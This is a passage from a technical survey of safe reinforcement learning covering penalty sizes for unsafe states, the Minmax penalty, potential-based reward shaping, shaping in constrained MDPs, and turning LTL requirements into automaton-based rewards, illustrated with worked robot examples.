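*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* sets H by hand. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate short runs, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. The paper tests H = 5 and H = 10 on four simulated walking and hopping robots and uses 10, which works slightly better. The robots earned about as much reward as those trained with other safe RL methods, or more, with a fraction of the safety violations, but they still fell during training. The paper's proof requires a set of predictions that always includes the actual outcome, and an algorithm that evaluates each action by the worst of them. The proof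 does not cover the tested algorithm, which uses the average prediction because using the worst one made it too cautious to explore.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a similar threshold for a penalty based on a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of each action. It makes the same assumption about H, and also makes assumptions about how the policy behaves in safe states, because the critic overestimates the risk of a safe state if the policy might later do something unsafe there.

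### When some risk is unavoidable

The two-route robot sometimes falls whichever route it takes, so the fork is not in the viability kernel, and the argument for deterministic systems does not apply. With a penalty of c for falling, the expected returns are

short route: 9.0 − 0.10c,
long route: 7.9 − 0.01c.

The two routes are equally good when 1.1 = 0.09c, so the long route is better when the penalty c is above about 12.2. This threshold is the riskier route's extra return divided by its extra risk. If the long route reduced the risk by only one percentage point for the same 1.1 loss in return, the penalty would have to be above 110.

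An appendix of *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* sketches a formula for random systems that depends on the same difference in risk. Let p be a limit on the risk of the actions that count as safe, and let q be the smallest probability with which any other action leads to failure within H steps. The formula divides by qγᴴ − p, so it gives a usable penalty only if the other actions are clearly riskier than the safe ones. The robot could meet this condition, because no route has a risk between 1% and 10%. But if some action has a risk of exactly p, then q cannot be larger than p, and the formula gives no penalty.

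A more serious problem is that discounting can make the agent prefer a policy that is more likely to fail. With γ = 0.9, certain failure at step 50 has a discounted penalty of only about 0.005c. A policy that fails at the next step with probability 1% and is safe from then on has an expected penalty of 0.009c. The agent therefore prefers certain failure, and a larger penalty strengthens this preference. In a deterministic system, a large penalty avoids this problem because a safe policy never incurs it. When every policy carries some risk, the penalty affects them all, and discounting can rank a riskier policy above a safer one.

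*RECREG* (2026) avoids the problem by discounting only in unsafe states, so a failure counts equally whenever it happens. It proves that, with this discounting, the optimal policy for avoiding penalties alone is "maximally safe", meaning that for any risk limit between 0 and 1, no other policy keeps the risk below that limit from a larger set of starting states. The size of the penalty doesn't matter because the objective includes no other reward. But the objective also doesn't include completing a task, so the policy is only useful alongside another one.

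### The Minmax penalty

For agents that do have a task, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that gives the optimal policy the lowest possible failure probability for any task rewards within a given range. The paper uses no discounting and assumes that every run eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe final state.

Their simplest example has a goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away. The agent loses 1 point per step, so without a penalty it scores best by entering the unsafe state, which ends the run sooner. If actions always work as intended, a penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. If the last step toward the goal often fails, the agent loses more points on repeated attempts, so the penalty must be larger.

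Their formula for the size of the penalty is

(r_max − r_min) · D / C,

where D and C now describe the environment. D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish a run. Multiplying it by the range of rewards gives a limit on how much a policy can gain by being reckless. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences. The formula therefore has the same form as the calculation for the robot, a gain in reward divided by a difference in risk, but it uses the largest possible gain and the smallest difference.

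For the robot, rewards range from −2 to 10, a run takes 2.1 steps on average (one to choose a route and 1.1 attempts), and C is 0.09. The formula gives a penalty of about 281, or 23 times what the robot needs. The 2023 version of *ROSARL* presents this formula as exact and claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The robot is a counterexample, because a penalty of 20 is enough to make the long route optimal. In a 2024 poster for a revised version, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds based on D and C. They also state that computing the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in all cases. The formula also fails when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because C is then 0 and the penalty is undefined.

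An agent that is still learning knows neither D nor C, so the 2023 paper replaces the formula with an estimate. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, including single rewards, and uses the difference as the penalty. This treats C as 1, which the paper justifies for deterministic environments. In random environments, the method relies on the estimates falling further each time the agent fails. For the robot, the highest value is 10. If the lowest is −2, the penalty is 12, just below the threshold, and the short route still scores higher, at 7.80 to 7.78. A few early falls could lower the lowest estimate enough to change the robot's final choice of route, so that choice would depend on luck during training.

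Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the estimate in a small grid world with a lava pit, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties close to 0 led to unsafe policies, and those close to 5 slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When actions were random more often, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths, but it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

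A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with any collision ending the run. Policies trained with the estimated penalty collided far less often than those trained with an ordinary RL algorithm or with two algorithms that cap a separate cost, even when the cap was 0. They also earned lower returns, partly because the reward favored driving straight toward the goal. The policies were neural networks, so the experiment supports the estimate as a practical rule but does not verify any particular failure probability. The newest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), still sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values, and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

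### Why a penalty does not select 5%

The robot's requirement allows a failure probability of 5%, but no penalty corresponds to that number:

| Penalty for a fall | Return, short route | Return, long route | Best choice | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 7.90 | Short | 10% |
| 10 | 8.00 | 7.80 | Short | 10% |
| 12.2 | 7.78 | 7.78 | Either | 1% to 10% |
| 15 | 7.50 | 7.75 | Long | 1% |
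| 100 | −1.00 | 6.90 | Long | 1% |

The best policy fails in 10% of runs when the penalty is below the threshold and in 1% when it is above. At the threshold, both routes have the same return, and so does every policy that chooses between them at random. One such policy fails exactly 5% of the time, but its return is no higher than the others', so a training algorithm could just as well end up with a policy that fails 10% of the time.

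Massiani and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond this example. When a task allows a limited risk above zero, the best policy within the limit generally has to choose actions at random, as the robot would. Adding a penalty turns the task into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Random choices can be optimal in that MDP only if the actions involved are equally good, and then safer and riskier policies are equally good too. They conclude that penalties alone are not suited to tasks with a risk limit above zero.

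A penalty can still ensure that the optimal policy stays within a limit, even if it does not come close to it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove such a result for tasks where the total cost of a run must stay under a budget. Their agent's state includes the cost so far, and it pays penalties once a run goes over budget. The argument is simple if going over budget costs a single penalty c. Suppose that one policy never violates the budget and has a return of R₀. The optimal policy, with return R before penalties and violation probability P, must do at least as well:

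R − cP ≥ R₀, so P ≤ (R − R₀)/c.

If the robot had a third route with no falls and a return of 5, then R could be at most 9, and a penalty of 80 would limit the failure probability to 4/80 = 5%. At this penalty, the robot would actually take the long route, which has a failure probability of 1%.

Jiang and colleagues assume that a policy with no violations exists, but the same calculation works for any policy with a known failure probability P₀:

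P ≤ P₀ + (R − R₀)/c.

Suppose an engineer has verified that the long route has a return of 7.9 and a failure probability of 1%. No run can earn more than 10, which is 2.1 above the long route's return, so a penalty of 52.5 limits the optimal policy's failure probability to 0.01 + 2.1/52.5 = 5%, even if the engineer knows nothing about the short route. Verifying one acceptable policy is therefore enough to choose a penalty.

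In a finite system like this one, without discounting, a large enough penalty gives the optimal policy the lowest achievable failure probability. That policy meets the 5% limit if any policy does. If even the safest policy fails in 6% of runs, no penalty can bring failures within the limit, and a very large one may make the agent overcautious.

### From the optimal policy to the trained one

These thresholds assume that the returns are known exactly, but during training they can only be estimated. With a penalty of 15, the long route is better by 0.25 points. A run on the short route earns either 10 or −15, so the robot would need about 4,000 runs on each route before that difference was twice its standard error. With a penalty of 100, the difference is 7.9 points, and about 80 runs are enough. But the size of the penalty has no effect on what the robot learns until its first fall, so after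 a few lucky runs on the short route, it has learned only that this route earns more.

The proof for deterministic systems relies on the values of safe states staying the same when the penalty rises, which may not hold for a neural network. All states share the network's weights, so training it to lower the value of an unsafe state can also change its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether any finite penalty is enough to make the optimal neural policy safe. Very large penalties can also make training numerically unstable.

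Some popular algorithms optimize for a different policy from the one the theorems describe. Soft actor-critic, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* builds on, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe, even in a deterministic system, because that policy takes every action with some positive probability.

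Suppose the policy has two actions, the temperature is 1, and the safe action is worth 5 points more than the unsafe one. The policy then takes the unsafe action 0.67% of the time, and has a 49% chance of taking it at least once in 100 such choices. If a larger penalty raises the difference to 10 points, the chance over 100 choices falls to 0.45%. If the temperature is then doubled, the chance returns to 49%. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature.

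The 2025 paper proves that a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. A large enough penalty also makes the most probable action safe in every state of the viability kernel. A policy that always takes its most probable action would then never fail, so turning off the random choices at deployment is safer in this setting. But this holds only if training has found the optimal policy.

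## When does reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Designers use penalties to change which policy is best, but they also add rewards to guide an agent through tasks where the real reward comes late or rarely. These added rewards can change the best policy by accident. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it gained reward for riding toward its goal and lost nothing for riding away.

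Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Without discounting, the bicycle would then lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by approaching it.

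### Why the added terms cancel

Over a run of T steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, so it cancels. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted last potential shrinks to 0 as the run continues. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run that starts in s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

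The expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The order of the other policies and the differences between their returns also stay the same, so Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This works for any bounded potential, even a badly chosen one, and the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

### Added rewards of other forms

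Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have this form, it makes a worse policy optimal in some MDP. The reason is easiest to see without discounting, where a potential adds the same amount, Φ(end) − Φ(start), to every path between two states. Suppose a designer's reward instead adds 3 points on path A and 1 point on path B, and both paths connect the same two states. In an MDP where B earns 1 point more than A in ordinary reward, B is the better path, but the added rewards make A's total 1 point higher.

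The converse guarantees only that such an MDP exists. In a particular MDP, many other added rewards also leave the best policy unchanged. For the two-route robot, a penalty of 5 for falling is not potential-based, but the short route is still best because the penalty is below the threshold of 12.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

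In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this freedom. They study bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, which help agents in games where points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Earlier methods for keeping the best policy unchanged either deduct the bonus later or phase it out during training. In this game, none beat the unmodified bonus. The new method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best. If the robot received a bonus of 3 for choosing the long route, that route's return would rise from 7.9 to 10.9, above the short route's 9.0. ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 1.1, so the short route would remain better. The total bonus then depends on the agent's choice, which a potential does not allow. The proof assumes exact values for every action, but in practice ADOPS has to use estimates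 from neural networks.

### What this means for safety

Shaping that cannot change the best policy cannot make an unsafe best policy safe. Suppose a designer wants the robot to take the long route and gives that route a potential of 5 and the short route a potential of −5. The fork, the goal and the fall have a potential of 0. Without discounting, the added rewards are:

| Step | Short route | Long route |
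|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | −5 | +5 |
| Attempt that ends where it began | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the goal or falling | +5 | −5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 5 points for choosing the long route and loses them when the run ends. The expected returns are still 9.0 for the short route and 7.9 for the long one, and the robot still falls in 10% of runs under the best policy. Other potentials for the two routes cancel in the same way, and a potential at the fork shifts both returns equally, so the short route always stays 1.1 points ahead.

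### The potential of an end state

The cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears only if the run goes on forever or its last state has a potential of 0. Otherwise, shaping can change which policy is best. In an example from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), an agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a goal with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped returns are 110 and 1,000, so the agent picks the goal with no reward.

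For the robot, a potential of −c on the fall has the same effect as a penalty of c, so the long route is better when c is above about 12.2. A potential of more than 12.2 on the goal would also make the long route better, because the robot reaches the goal more often by that route. A designer may want this result, but the theorem no longer applies, and the potential, like a penalty, has to be large enough to change which route is better.

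This problem does not arise in the original theorem, where runs are infinite. A robot that stayed in the fallen state forever would receive −γc + c = (1 − γ)c at every further step, and these rewards would add up to exactly what it lost by falling. Training programs usually end the run at the fall, so the robot never recovers the loss.

The same condition applies when a program stops a run after a fixed number of steps, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). The last state's potential must count as 0. Otherwise, the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

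### Faster learning

If a penalty or a constraint already makes the best policy safe, potential-based shaping can help the agent find it sooner. With a penalty of 15 for falling, for example, the robot would need about 4,000 runs on each route to tell from the returns alone that the long one is better.

The designer could set each state's potential to the best expected return from there: 7.75 at the fork, 7.50 on the short route, 9.75 on the long route (where the robot has already paid the 2 points for choosing it) and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards for the first step are

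long route: −2 + 9.75 − 7.75 = 0,
short route: 0 + 7.50 − 7.75 = −0.25.

The robot can now identify the better route after a single step. In general, with this potential, the best action has an expected shaped return of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

Computing the exact values would mean solving the task first, so designers use approximations. In one of the grid worlds from the 1999 paper, each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward remaining.

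An algorithm that only compares the returns of whole runs gains nothing from this, because shaping shifts all returns from the same start by the same constant. The benefit goes to algorithms that update their estimates after each step, such as Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step moves it toward

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

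Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as different starting estimates. Imagine two learners with the same experience. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its estimates start out higher by Φ(s) in every state s. The shaped learner's error at each step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

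and the unshaped learner's error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same number, so both learners make the same update and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. With the usual rules for choosing actions, the two learners behave identically.

A potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually replaces. For example, the robot without a penalty might have potentials of 5 on the long route and −5 on the short one. In the unshaped learner's terms, the first try of each route moves its estimate toward −2 + 5 = 3 for the long route and toward −5 for the short one. A robot that then always picks the higher estimate stays on the long route and falls in only 1% of runs, but only because it has not finished learning. If it keeps exploring, the estimates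 approach 7.9 for the long route and 9.0 for the short one, and it switches to the short route.

### When shaping slows learning

The theorem concerns the returns of policies and does not cover which policy an algorithm finds in limited time. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. High starting estimates avoid this in deterministic environments because they lead the agent to try unexplored actions, some of which may be unsafe.

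Shaping can fail to help even when the potential is the best achievable return from each state. Müller and Kudenko trained agents with this potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates of each action's value started at 0, but it had not found a good policy after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. At 1, every action looks better than it is, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent may keep repeating it.

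Starting estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states raises the reward for each step between non-end states by b. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual reward per step. After this shift, an agent's first experience of an action raises the action's estimate if the potential increases enough and lowers it if the potential falls.

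End states must keep a potential of 0, which can cause problems in safety tasks. With γ = 0.99, a starting estimate of 0 and a reward of −1 per step, b is 1 and the shift is −100. Any step into an end state then adds 100 to the reward, whether the agent reaches the goal or crashes. The best policy does not change, but early in training the agent may learn to end runs as soon as possible, even by crashing.

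### Potentials from language and vision models

A poor potential can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, so the potential can come from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show pairs of images to a small vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) and ask which image in each pair is closer to the goal. They train a potential on the answers and set it to 0 in end states.

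On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the models chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time. Always picking the same image would have scored 49.5%. In the five tasks where the models beat that score, agents learned faster than with the task reward alone, and in the other two the gain was slight. When the same kind of judgments were used directly as an extra reward, they hindered learning in three of the five tasks.

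Müller and Kudenko also tested the effect of errors by replacing the model with simulated answers whose accuracy they set. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent learned to open a door, although it did worse than the unshaped agent early in training. An unreliable model can therefore guide exploration without changing what counts as safe, provided it does not affect the penalty or the constraint.

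The guarantee depends on using the potential correctly. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress toward the current one from 0 to 1. They use these scores as a potential and argue that even completely wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged. But their formula uses the same subgoal for both potentials in a step, so the terms do not cancel when the subgoal changes.

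Suppose an agent reaches a door with a score of 1, and the next subgoal, opening it, starts with a score of 0.1. Without discounting, the next step deducts only 0.1, so the agent keeps 0.9 points for changing subgoals. Using the new subgoal to compute the potential at the end of the step that reaches the door would fix this. The paper's numerical check used a three-state MDP without subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem.

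### Shaping in a constrained MDP

In a constrained MDP, a separate cost signal represents safety, and its expected total must stay under a budget. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, shape only the reward. In their version of cart-pole, the cart has to tilt the pole to pass under an obstacle hanging above the track. Colliding, dropping the pole and leaving the track count as costs. The shaping potential combines progress toward the target with comfort, meaning a small pole angle, and gives comfort more weight as the cart approaches the target.

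Shaping the reward with a potential does not change the costs, so the same policies stay within the budget. It also preserves their order by return, so the best permitted policy stays the same. This holds in runs that end with a violation, a timeout or success only if the potential is 0 at each of these ends.

Shaping the cost signal is riskier. If each step's cost changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy's expected total cost shifts by −Φ(s₀), just as its return would. The original requirement

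cost ≤ d

then becomes

shaped cost ≤ d − Φ(s₀).

The designer has to shift the budget too, or give the starting state a potential of 0. If the starting state is random, the shift is its average potential.

Suppose each fall costs 1 and the robot's budget is 0.05. The short route has an expected cost of 0.10, and the other route 0.01. A potential of 0.05 at the fork lowers these to shaped costs of 0.05 and −0.04. If the budget remains at 0.05, the short route now appears to meet it, although the robot still falls in 10% of runs. A potential of −0.05 instead raises the original costs to 0.15 and 0.06, so no policy appears to meet the budget.

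An experiment in *RECREG* shows that shaping costs can have very different effects in practice. The task was a grid world whose safety rule required a 22-state automaton to track. *RECREG* compared two potentials based on this automaton. Automated shaping gave higher values to automaton states closer to a violation, so approaching a violation raised the cost. Cycle-based shaping used the number of steps needed to return to the automaton's initial state and gave violations an infinite potential.

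| Learning method | Automated shaping | Cycle-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, with a separate backup policy for safety | Slightly unstable, worse final policy | More stable, reached the best result |
| Q-learning with a fixed weight on cost | Collapsed to a safe policy with no reward | Improved both safety and reward |

The paper attributes the collapse to how sensitive the fixed-weight method is to small changes in the costs. Discounting may be another reason for RECREG's backup policy. Its costs are not discounted until a violation occurs, so a shaping term with γ below 1 would not cancel. Each step spent in an automaton state with potential v would lower the total cost by (1 − γ)v, which would favor staying close to a violation.

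Cycle-based shaping assigns an infinite potential to violations, which amounts to an unlimited penalty. The improvement in safety may have come from that penalty rather than from faster learning, so it is not evidence for the theorem either.

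## Can a logical requirement be turned into a reward?

A penalty can discourage an agent from entering an unsafe state, but many requirements concern the order or repetition of events over a whole run. Suppose a robot has to visit rooms A and B again and again and never enter room C. In LTL, the logic for requirements on whole runs, this is

G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬C

where G F A ("always eventually A") means that however long the robot has been running, it will visit A again. Rewards for being in particular rooms don't express this. If every step in A or B earns one point, for example, the robot can collect the maximum by staying in A forever. The standard approach is to translate the formula into an automaton and base the reward on the automaton's steps.

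### The automaton as memory

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the label of each room the robot enters and updates its own state. Existing software can construct one from an LTL formula. For the patrol, three states are enough:

| Automaton state | On entering A | On entering B | On entering C | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A is next | go to 2 | stay in 1 | go to 3 | stay in 1 |
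| 2: B is next | stay in 2 | go to 1 (accepting) | go to 3 | stay in 2 |
| 3: violated | stay in 3 | stay in 3 | stay in 3 | stay in 3 |

The accepting step completes a round. A run satisfies the requirement if and only if it contains infinitely many accepting steps, because a robot completes no more rounds once it enters C or stops visiting A or B. An automaton with this kind of condition is called a Büchi automaton.

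During training, a program runs the automaton beside the MDP and gives the agent both states as input. The combined model is called the product MDP. In a corridor between A and B, the right direction depends on which room comes next, but a deterministic policy that sees only the robot's location always turns the same way. The product has separate states for "corridor, A is next" and "corridor, B is next". A building with 50 rooms has at most 150 product states. The program needs only the labels to update the automaton, so the transition probabilities can be unknown. According to *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), most papers in the field use this method and then apply an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning to the product.

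Some requirements, such as "eventually stay in A forever", have no deterministic Büchi automaton, because no finite part of a run shows that the final stay has begun. The usual solution is a limit-deterministic automaton, which guesses when the stay begins and is deterministic from then on. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the guess an extra action for the agent. The agent cannot take back a wrong guess, but it can guess differently in the next run.

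### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton with a number on each transition, which the agent receives as its reward. It has a set of states, an initial state, and rules for updating the state and assigning the reward after each step. Designers can write one by hand, without starting from a logical formula.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why the extra memory matters. A car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, and the objective is its long-run average reward per step. Rewards that depend only on the current step can't distinguish a car that visits once and then drives around forever from one that never visits, because a single step doesn't affect a long-run average. A reward machine with the states "no visit yet", "one visit" and "more than one" can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state and 0 in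 the others.

### Why the first rewards could favor the wrong policy

Suppose a loose wire blocks the short corridor between A and B. The robot can take a detour, which makes each round 20 steps long, or try to fix the wire. The repair succeeds with probability 0.8, and each round then takes 10 steps. Otherwise, the robot breaks down permanently in the corridor. The detour therefore satisfies the patrol requirement with probability 1, and the repair with probability 0.8.

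If each completed round earns 1 point and γ is 0.99, the detour has a return of 4.5 and the repair attempt has a return of 7.6, ignoring the time the repair takes. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because in the long run the detour earns 0.05 points per step and the repair earns 0.8 · 0.10 = 0.08. The example comes from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), but the round lengths here are invented.

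The first scheme for learning from LTL without a model, which Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014, also had this problem. It used a different kind of automaton, which marks some steps as good and others as bad, and it rewarded the good ones and penalized the bad ones. They claimed that a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 would make the optimal policy satisfy the requirement with probability 1 whenever some policy can. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples. In the patrol, the bad steps are those in C. A robot that breaks down in the corridor never enters C, so it never receives the penalty, however large it is.

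The 2023 paper solves this by ranking the two objectives. The agent first maximizes the probability of completing infinitely many rounds, and uses the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. With this ranking, Q-learning found a patrol that avoids the wire. The reward can then encode preferences that the formula doesn't specify, such as fetching the mail before the coffee so the coffee stays hot.

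### Rewards that approach the satisfaction probability

Hahn and colleagues corrected the reward itself in 2018. At each accepting step, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if it does. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so a policy's expected return is the probability that a run ends this way. That probability is 1 for the detour, however long the rounds are, and 0.8 for the repair.

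The return can still be too high for a run that completes only finitely many rounds. A robot that always breaks down after ten rounds violates the requirement, but its chance of earning the point before then is 65% with ζ = 0.9 and 1% with ζ = 0.999. The return approaches the probability of satisfying the requirement as ζ approaches 1.

A high ζ makes learning slow. With ζ = 0.999, the robot on the detour completes an average of 1,000 rounds, or 20,000 steps, before it receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a version that gives rewards earlier. According to Alur and colleagues, it discounts only at steps that earn a reward.

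Without discounting, Q-learning can also converge to wrong values. If every estimate starts at 1, a state from which the robot can only go in circles keeps the value 1. An agent without a model cannot identify such states in advance, as model checkers do.

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting everywhere, with two different factors. An accepting step earns 1 − γ_B, and the agent discounts everything after it by γ_B. All other steps earn nothing and have the discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must approach 1 much more slowly:

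(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0.

One way to achieve this is to choose a small r and set γ_B = 1 − r and γ = 1 − r². If the robot patrols forever, its rewards then add up to almost

r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1,

because the steps between rounds cost very little. If it completes only k rounds, the sum is at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which goes to 0 as r does. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's return approaches its probability of satisfying the requirement.

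For the loose wire, the returns are:

| r | γ | Detour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| → 0 | → 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The repair still has the higher return when r = 0.1, but when r = 0.01 the detour does, so the optimal policy is the right one even though its return is well below 1.

An engineer cannot determine the right r from the formula alone. Suppose the detour passes through a door that opens with probability 1% at each attempt. The detour still satisfies the requirement with probability 1, but with r = 0.01 its return falls to 0.46, and the repair again has the higher return. The threshold depends on the door's probability, which an agent without a model doesn't know. Alur and colleagues point out that the random-ending scheme has the same drawback, and that in practice people choose a large default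 value. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives this choice and the amount of data needed as the two reasons why existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical.

### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can remove the need for a threshold, even for the simple requirement "eventually reach the goal".

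Suppose a robot can reach its goal by the stairs or by an elevator. The stairs take one step, but the robot falls with probability 10% and then never arrives. The elevator comes with probability 0.1% at each step, so a robot that waits for it arrives with probability 1. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, taking the stairs has a return of 0.90 and waiting has a return of 0.91, so the optimal policy waits. If the elevator comes with probability 0.01% instead, waiting still succeeds with probability 1, but its return is 0.50, so the optimal policy takes the stairs.

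The proof extends this to every possible reward. If the elevator never came, only the stairs would lead to the goal, so a correct reward must give a safe climb a higher return than waiting forever, by some margin. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t add up to less than half of that margin. If the elevator does come, but so rarely that the robot is almost certain to wait longer than t steps, the return from waiting is close to that of waiting forever, even though the robot will reach the goal. If the risk of falling is small enough, the stairs then have a higher return than the elevator but a lower probability of success.

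The argument holds for any reward machine, and even for rewards that depend on the entire history of the run. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. If the probabilities are known, a suitable discount factor can exist, as in the first version of the elevator.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

More data doesn't solve the problem either. An algorithm with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee finds a nearly optimal policy with high confidence after a number of samples fixed in advance. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that this guarantee is possible only for requirements that are always either satisfied or violated within a fixed number of steps.

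Their example amounts to a gate with two buttons. At each press, one button opens the gate with probability p, and the other locks it for good with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The requirement is to get through eventually, and the agent doesn't know which button is which. Until it has seen the gate open or lock, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. To choose the right button with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

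log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For 90% confidence, this is 161 presses if p is 1%, about 16,000 if p is 0.01%, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is always enough. "Never lock the gate" is just as hard to learn.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If the requirement is to get through within 100 presses and p is 0.01%, even the right button succeeds only 1% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most one percentage point. If p is large, the agent soon observes which button works.

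Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on the two-button problem and a second task. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-button problem, the algorithms needed more and more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee for safety over unbounded time. An action with no risk and one with a one-in-a-million risk per step produce the same data in almost any experiment of realistic length. But if each is repeated forever, the first is safe with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

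### Ways around the negative results

The result about discounted rewards does not rule out other ways of adding up rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* translates every LTL requirement into a reward machine. Any policy that maximizes the machine's long-run average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the requirement, whatever the transition probabilities. The machine identifies loops in the product MDP that satisfy the requirement and that the robot can follow forever. It gives a reward of 1 for every step on a chosen loop and 0 once the robot leaves it. On the detour, the robot averages 1 because the machine gives rewards per step and not per round. A policy that attempts the repair averages at most 0.8.

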